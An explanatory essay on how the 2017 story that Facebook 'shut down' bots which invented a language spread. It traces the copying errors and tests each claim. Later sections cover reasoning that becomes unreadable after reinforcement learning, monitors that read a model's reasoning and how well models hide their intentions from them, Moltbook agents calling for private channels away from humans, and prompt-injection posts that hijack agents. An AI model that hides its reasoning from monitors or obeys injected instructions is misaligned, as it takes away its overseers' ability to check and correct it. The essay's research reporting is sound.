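These could have been honest mistakes. Digital Journal had already written "recently", and a reporter who first sees a story on a Sunday can easily assume it happened that day. But the timing was easy to check. Osho News' *FB shuts down AI robots after they start talking to each other*, a repost apparently taken from the Independent, noted that Facebook's paper was more than a month old and had only just begun to attract interest. It also said that the researchers had not panicked, although its headline still claimed the robots had been shut down.

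### Tracing who copied whom

Within days, the Indian fact-checking site BOOM traced one chain of copying. Most Indian outlets had taken the story from IANS, which had cited a 30 July report in Tech Times, and Tech Times had linked to a 29 July story on the news site Inquisitr. BOOM found that Inquisitr and other sites had copied the bots' strange conversation from Wilson's article and used it selectively to evoke *The Terminator*. BOOM's timeline, which reached more readers through Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI after bots invent own* (2017), misdates Zuckerberg's livestream to 24 July. He spoke on Sunday 23 July, though it may already have been Monday in India.

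Copying errors support this reconstruction. Bob's first line in LaFrance's transcript is "i can i i everything else". In Wilson's article it became "I can can I I everything else", with capital letters and a second "can". Two writers are unlikely to make that slip independently, so the extra "can" indicates that a quotation goes back to Wilson's article. It appears in IFLScience's article, the Santiago Times's copy of Tech Times and Wehner's story. BOOM's article has it too, though the error shows only where a writer got the words, not whether the article is good.

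A second family goes back to Digital Journal. Digital Journal's version of the line is "I can i i everything else", without the extra "can". It also quotes one of Bob's later lines, so its writer had probably seen the longer transcript as well as Wilson's article. Thubron and PC Gamer both credit Digital Journal, print "I can i i" and cut Alice off after her third "to me". Tracy's Daily Dot article fits neither family. It credits Tech Times but prints the whole transcript in its original lower case, including the dots, so Tracy must have found the transcript elsewhere, perhaps in the British newspaper Metro, which the article also credits.

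A technical mistake by Wilson also spread to other coverage. He described the two competing agents as a "generative adversarial network", a different technique in which one network produces imitations, such as fake photographs, and a second tries to tell them from the real thing. Facebook's agents were negotiating, and neither was judging whether the other's output was genuine. McKay (2017) took the mistake from Wilson in one of the best-known corrections of the story, published by the technology site Gizmodo on 31 July and also carried by Gizmodo Australia. McKay described the way the story had spread as "a game of content telephone".

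### Who was to blame

Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" in a Facebook post on 31 July, and the first corrections mostly blamed journalists. Quartz named BGR and Digital Journal and counted "dozens of similarly misleading articles". In The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots*, Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher about to join Carnegie Mellon University, also assigned "some amount of the responsibility" to big corporate laboratories that were "aggressively promoting their breakthroughs". He objected especially to company blogs that look like journalism but make little effort to be objective. The Register agreed, noting that technology companies like to describe their programs with words such as "imagination" and "reasoning".

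Lipton also criticized the press. In a later Guardian essay by Oscar Schwartz, excerpted in Memex's *The unhinged discourse around AI*, he recalls watching "interesting-ish research" turn into "sensationalized crap".

His complaint about the laboratories has some basis here. The words "their own language" came from Facebook's blog, where the company also boasted that its bots could "think intelligently about what to say". Facebook was also slow to respond. BOOM noted that the company had issued no statement, and Batra's post came after most of the damage was done. But Facebook had explained on the blog how the researchers kept the agents in English, and other people added the panic and the shutdown to the story.

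Batra has since put more emphasis on the audience's role. Kahn (2026) interviewed him for *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, after similar headlines about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where some posts called for private channels away from humans. Batra thought people keep wanting "to see agency" in programs whose behaviour has an ordinary mechanical explanation, and that this "tells us more about ourselves than the bots". He added that the Moltbook agents had no doubt learned from text that included the 2017 coverage.

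Wilson told BOOM he understood that Facebook had reprogrammed the bots to speak English. On whether Facebook had briefly shut them down to do so, he said "I mean, probably?" and added that this was a point "where literalism is difficult". That is a fair defence of the sentence "Then they stopped it", but a weaker defence of putting such an ambiguous sentence at the top of an article. It does little to defend the writers who came after him. Thubron and PC Gamer both correctly explained, towards the end of their articles, that Facebook wanted bots that could talk to people, but their headlines had Facebook "shuts down" or "kills" an AI.

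## Which parts of the merged story were true

Coverage that merged the two stories claimed that Facebook's chatbots had invented a language, that they had dropped English because it was too slow, that Facebook had panicked and shut them down, and that all this proved Musk right. Only the first claim holds up reasonably well, though nobody has shown what the words meant.

### "They invented a language"

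The public evidence was mostly one conversation of twelve messages. Bob's messages include "you i everything else" and "i i can i i i everything else", each followed by a row of full stops, and one is just "i" and more full stops. Alice's messages use only two sentences, both with "to me" repeated over and over. "Balls have zero to me" appears four times, once with the digit 0, and "balls have a ball to me" appears twice.

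In remarks to Fast Co. Design that Snopes reprinted, Dhruv Batra described how such repetition could carry meaning. He said that agents "invent codewords for themselves", and that saying "the" five times might mean wanting five copies of an item. He compared this to the shorthand that groups of people develop. A code could easily start that way, but Batra was explaining how such codes can work, not translating Bob and Alice's conversation, which doesn't contain the word "the".

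Simple counting fits the transcript rather badly. "To me" appears eight times in each of Alice's "zero" messages, but the pool in Facebook's game never held more than seven items in total. The number of "i"s in Bob's messages runs 3, 1, 5, 1, 5, 3. These could be changing offers, but Alice's replies don't follow them. She gives exactly the same answer to Bob's second message, which has one "i", and his third, which has five.

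In 2026 Kahn gave a neater translation of "i i can i i i everything else" as "I'll have three, and you have everything else", without naming a source. Lewis and colleagues gave no translation in their paper, and neither Batra nor Mike Lewis offered this one in their public replies in 2017. The translation works only if the three "i"s after "can" are read as a number and the two before it are ignored. Checking it would require knowing which items were in the pool and what split the agents entered at the end, and the published transcript includes neither. Nobody appears to have verified the translation, so it is best treated as a guess.

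Nextgov carried a Facebook spokesperson's remark to LaFrance that such conversations sometimes still ended in a deal. This is some evidence that the messages worked, but the spokesperson didn't say how often it happened, and a deal doesn't prove that the agents understood each other. Two agents trained together could enter matching splits regardless of their messages if, for instance, one had learned to always claim the hats and the other to always leave them.

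*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar result in agents trained on simple games in which they could also send messages. In one case, an agent's messages gave information about what it would do next, so it seemed to be communicating, but the messages had no effect on the other agent. One way to rule this out is to change a message and see whether the other agent then acts differently. Lewis and colleagues reported no such test on their drifted agents.

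Whether the result was a language depends partly on what "language" means. Lewis told Snopes that "in some sense, they had a simple language" which was hard for people to understand, and that this was not "particularly surprising". Mark Liberman, who published his full answers to LaFrance on Language Log, thought the everyday word was acceptable, since people already call a computer's ones and zeros "machine language". He doubted that it resembled a human language, because it was unclear that the process would produce the usual structure of words, phrases and sentences. He called it "a sort of PR stunt built on an experimental accident", and said he would bet a substantial sum that nothing directly descended from it would be around in ten years.

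Ryan Lowe, then a doctoral student at McGill University and an intern at OpenAI, was stricter. He told The Register that what agents invent for such limited tasks is "very simple and never language-like", because nobody has taught them syntax or grammar. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, a paper from September 2017, supports him. Two agents played a game that required them to exchange information, and most of the codes they invented earned nearly perfect scores. But people could not interpret the codes, and the parts of a message did not combine to give the meaning of the whole. "Code" is probably a better word than "language" for whatever Bob and Alice had, and some of the transcript may have been noise.

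### "English was too slow"

PC Gamer put this explanation in its headline, and more careful writers repeated versions of it. Rash (2017) wrote in *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry* that the bots "received points for efficiency". Kahn called the private language "the most efficient way to negotiate with another bot". But the bots earned points only for the items they won, and they lost none for long messages.

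The transcript counts against the claim. Alice's "zero" messages are 20 words long, while the people in Facebook's dataset averaged 7.6 words per turn. Each of these messages also ends on a stray "to", which suggests that the program cut it off at a length limit. In one of Lewis and colleagues' examples, an agent that still wrote in English won the maximum score with "I need the hats and you can have the rest", which is half as long as Alice's messages.

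Researchers usually have to reward brevity to get it. *Learning to communicate* (2017), which OpenAI published three months before Facebook's paper, describes agents that had to direct one another around a simple two-dimensional world using abstract symbols that started with no meaning. The agents tended to repeat one symbol with gaps in between, rather like Morse code. They began to use concise messages and a larger vocabulary only after the researchers slightly penalised every utterance and favoured finishing the task quickly.

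The idea of speed may come from Fast Co. Design, where Mark Wilson described software that could bargain with "more speed and efficiency" than people. Batra's comparison with shorthand might also have encouraged it, since people use shorthand to save time. But Batra's explanation was only that there was "no reward to sticking to English language", which explains why the agents could leave English but doesn't imply that they gained anything by leaving.

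### "Facebook panicked and shut it down"

Batra answered this claim in a Facebook post that Netimperative dates to the evening of Monday 31 July. As quoted in Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017), he wrote that agents inventing their own language might alarm outsiders but was "a well-established sub-field of AI", with decades of publications behind it. He said that agents trying to solve a task often find "unintuitive ways" to get more reward. He argued that changing an experiment's settings in response was not "shutting down AI"; if it were, every researcher would be doing that each time they stopped a running program.

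Lewis told Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." Giving slightly more detail than Batra, he said that in some experiments the agents weren't using English words as people do, "so we stopped those experiments" and used additional techniques to get the behaviour the team wanted. The rest of his answer repeats Batra's sentences almost word for word, with "stop a job" in place of "kill a job", so the two statements shouldn't count as independent accounts. A Facebook spokesperson gave Rash much the same reason, that a private language "wasn't what they set out to investigate".

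Facebook had reason to deny a panic, but other evidence supports the denial. Lewis and colleagues mentioned the drift in only one sentence of their paper. They also released their code and data publicly, which would have been odd if the software had frightened them. In December 2017, Yarats and Lewis published a follow-up on the same game, in which agents again practised by negotiating with another model. Even before this practice, their new agent averaged 6.75 points against the older type of imitation agent, which scored 5.33 when playing against its own type.

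A small part of the claim is true. The researchers stopped some training runs, changed the method and carried on, all before anyone outside Facebook heard of the experiment.

Several corrections introduced new mistakes. The Register wrote that no AI had been killed and that, instead, "a software bug was found and fixed". But the program did what its programmers had specified. They had left English out of the score, so they needed to change the training. The Register may have got the idea of a bug from Wilson, who had written that the researchers "realized they'd made a mistake in programming". Netimperative wrote that the chatbots kept "stressing their own name", but no name appears in any of the messages. Business Standard, while reporting Batra's complaint, repeated that the new language had "reportedly" led the researchers to shut the systems down.

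### "It proved Musk right"

The agents in Facebook's experiment could type messages and enter a division of books, hats and balls. Their behaviour is no evidence about the threat to civilisation that Musk feared, or about the better medicine and safer cars that Zuckerberg expected. Even if Facebook's engineers had shut the agents down out of fear, that would not have shown that their fear was justified.

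Snopes asked Lewis whether letting AI systems develop their own languages was inherently dangerous. He said no, because such systems "are always trying to achieve the goals that were given to them by people". This doesn't answer Musk very well, because in his example of an investment fund, the AI starts a war while pursuing exactly the goal that its owners gave it. The chatbots are a tiny, harmless example of the same gap between what people ask for and what they take for granted. The researchers rewarded them for points and assumed they would keep using English, but the chatbots drifted away from it during training. Zuckerberg's side can also cite the episode, because the people building the system noticed the problem and fixed it with techniques that Lewis called established.

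The best argument that the experiment mattered is about whether people can read what an AI system writes. In 2017 an unreadable agent was merely useless as a negotiator. Today's reasoning models write out their working, called a "chain of thought", before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs that a model is cheating or planning something harmful. Much of the training rewards only a correct final answer, so, as with Bob and Alice, the reward does nothing to keep the working readable.

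### Unreadable reasoning in 2025 and 2026

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied this kind of training mathematically. They defined a model's language drift as

LD(π) = average over prompts x of D(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))

Here P is the probability that a person would write a given reasoning and answer in response to x, and π is the probability that the model would. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when P and π match and grows without limit as the model's probability of writing what people would write approaches zero. Sullivan and Koller proved that a model can drift arbitrarily far without its reward ever falling, because the reward depends only on the answer. They point out that rewarding only the answer permits drift but doesn't by itself cause it. Supervised training limits how far the model can drift, since it has to keep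 imitating a fixed set of examples.

To see when drift happens, they trained three small language models (Llama, Gemma and Qwen) on school maths problems, running each kind of training five times per model. They then showed other models part of the trained models' working, without the question, and asked them to guess the answer. Working that is easy to follow should make the answer easier to guess.

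Llama and Gemma wrote working that was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised training, even when the two versions were about equally accurate. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Qwen could already answer about 60% of the problems before training, while the other two could answer less than 10%, so Sullivan and Koller concluded that drift arises when a model has to discover a new way of solving problems. Separately trained copies of Llama and Gemma were also worse at following each other's working after reinforcement learning, which suggests that each copy had drifted differently. The study used small models and only one set of problems, and the drift was much milder than Bob and Alice's.

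Sullivan and Koller also proved that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. This doesn't establish that developers cannot keep reasoning readable without losing performance, though they took it to suggest so, because their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. A model that reasoned in perfect English and was always certain of the right answer would count as infinitely far from human language, because people sometimes get the answer wrong. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but reply that on problems too hard for people, typical human reasoning followed by a correct answer would mean that the words had changed their meaning. But a model could instead write correct reasoning that few people would have thought of, in plain English that anybody could read, and this would also count as drift.

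Anthropic used older models to summarise several hundred thousand transcripts from across the training of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one leading model (*System Card*, 2026). In a few reinforcement learning tasks with very long reasoning, the text filled up with invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis. The worst case was a card puzzle that the model, near the end of training, would start in ordinary language before gradually shifting to strings of card names, arrows, skulls and occasional screams. It usually returned to normal language shortly before using a tool or replying to a person.

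This drift happened without a second agent to share a code with. Anthropic found no sign of unexpected coherent goals and little sign of deception. The finished model's reasoning was denser than earlier models' and, on rare occasions, almost completely illegible. But in tests, the model was generally worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, at hiding its intentions from a monitor that read its reasoning.

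A later test weakened one report of unreadable reasoning. Jose (2025) reported in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into its reasoning. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the test with R1 hosted by a different company. About 20% of the original samples scored 7 or more for illegibility. None did in the new run, and R1 also got more answers right, so the first host had probably set the model up badly. Jose found this convincing and conceded that the paper "doesn't substantiate some of its claims". Sullivan and Koller still cite the paper as evidence of drift. Anthropic's finding doesn't have this weakness, because it comes from the company's own training records.

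### Moltbook

The alarm over Moltbook in early 2026 was similar. Moltbook is a discussion forum much like Reddit, except that people may only read it. One technology site reported that an AI there was urging others to invent a secret language, and Musk said these were "the very early stages of the singularity", the point when some people expect AI progress to run beyond human control. Batra told Kahn that it felt like watching the "same movie play out over and over again". He thought people were now hearing "an echo of an echo of an echo" of the 2017 coverage.

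The Facebook and Moltbook stories are alike mostly in how they were covered. Bob and Alice's English degraded during reinforcement learning. The agents on Moltbook, as Kahn explains, ran on finished models that were no longer learning, so nothing that happened on the site could reinforce a private code. Their calls for a secret channel were also perfectly readable, unlike text that has drifted from normal English. Models like these are likely to produce such calls on a forum for bots because they were trained mainly on human writing, which includes a lot of science fiction about plotting machines and many forum posts in which people suggest moving to private messages.

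Kahn wrote that these models learn "only a tiny bit" through reinforcement learning, which probably understates its role in the reasoning models of 2026. But rewards for solving maths or coding problems would give an agent no particular reason to ask for privacy on a forum, so imitation is still the more likely cause. Some of the posts may not have come from agents acting on their own. A researcher traced two of the three most viral screenshots about private communication to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps, and found that the third showed a post that didn't exist. Users can also prompt their agents to write whatever they like.

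Moltbook's real dangers were mostly ordinary security problems. Its agents could act on their owners' computers, and one analysis found hidden instructions meant to hijack other agents in 2.6% of posts. The security firm Wiz also found an exposed database containing 1.5 million API keys, the credentials that give programs access to online services. Kahn also thought that private codes could return if developers build agents that keep learning from rewards while they work with one another. That would be much closer to what Facebook's agents were doing in 2017.
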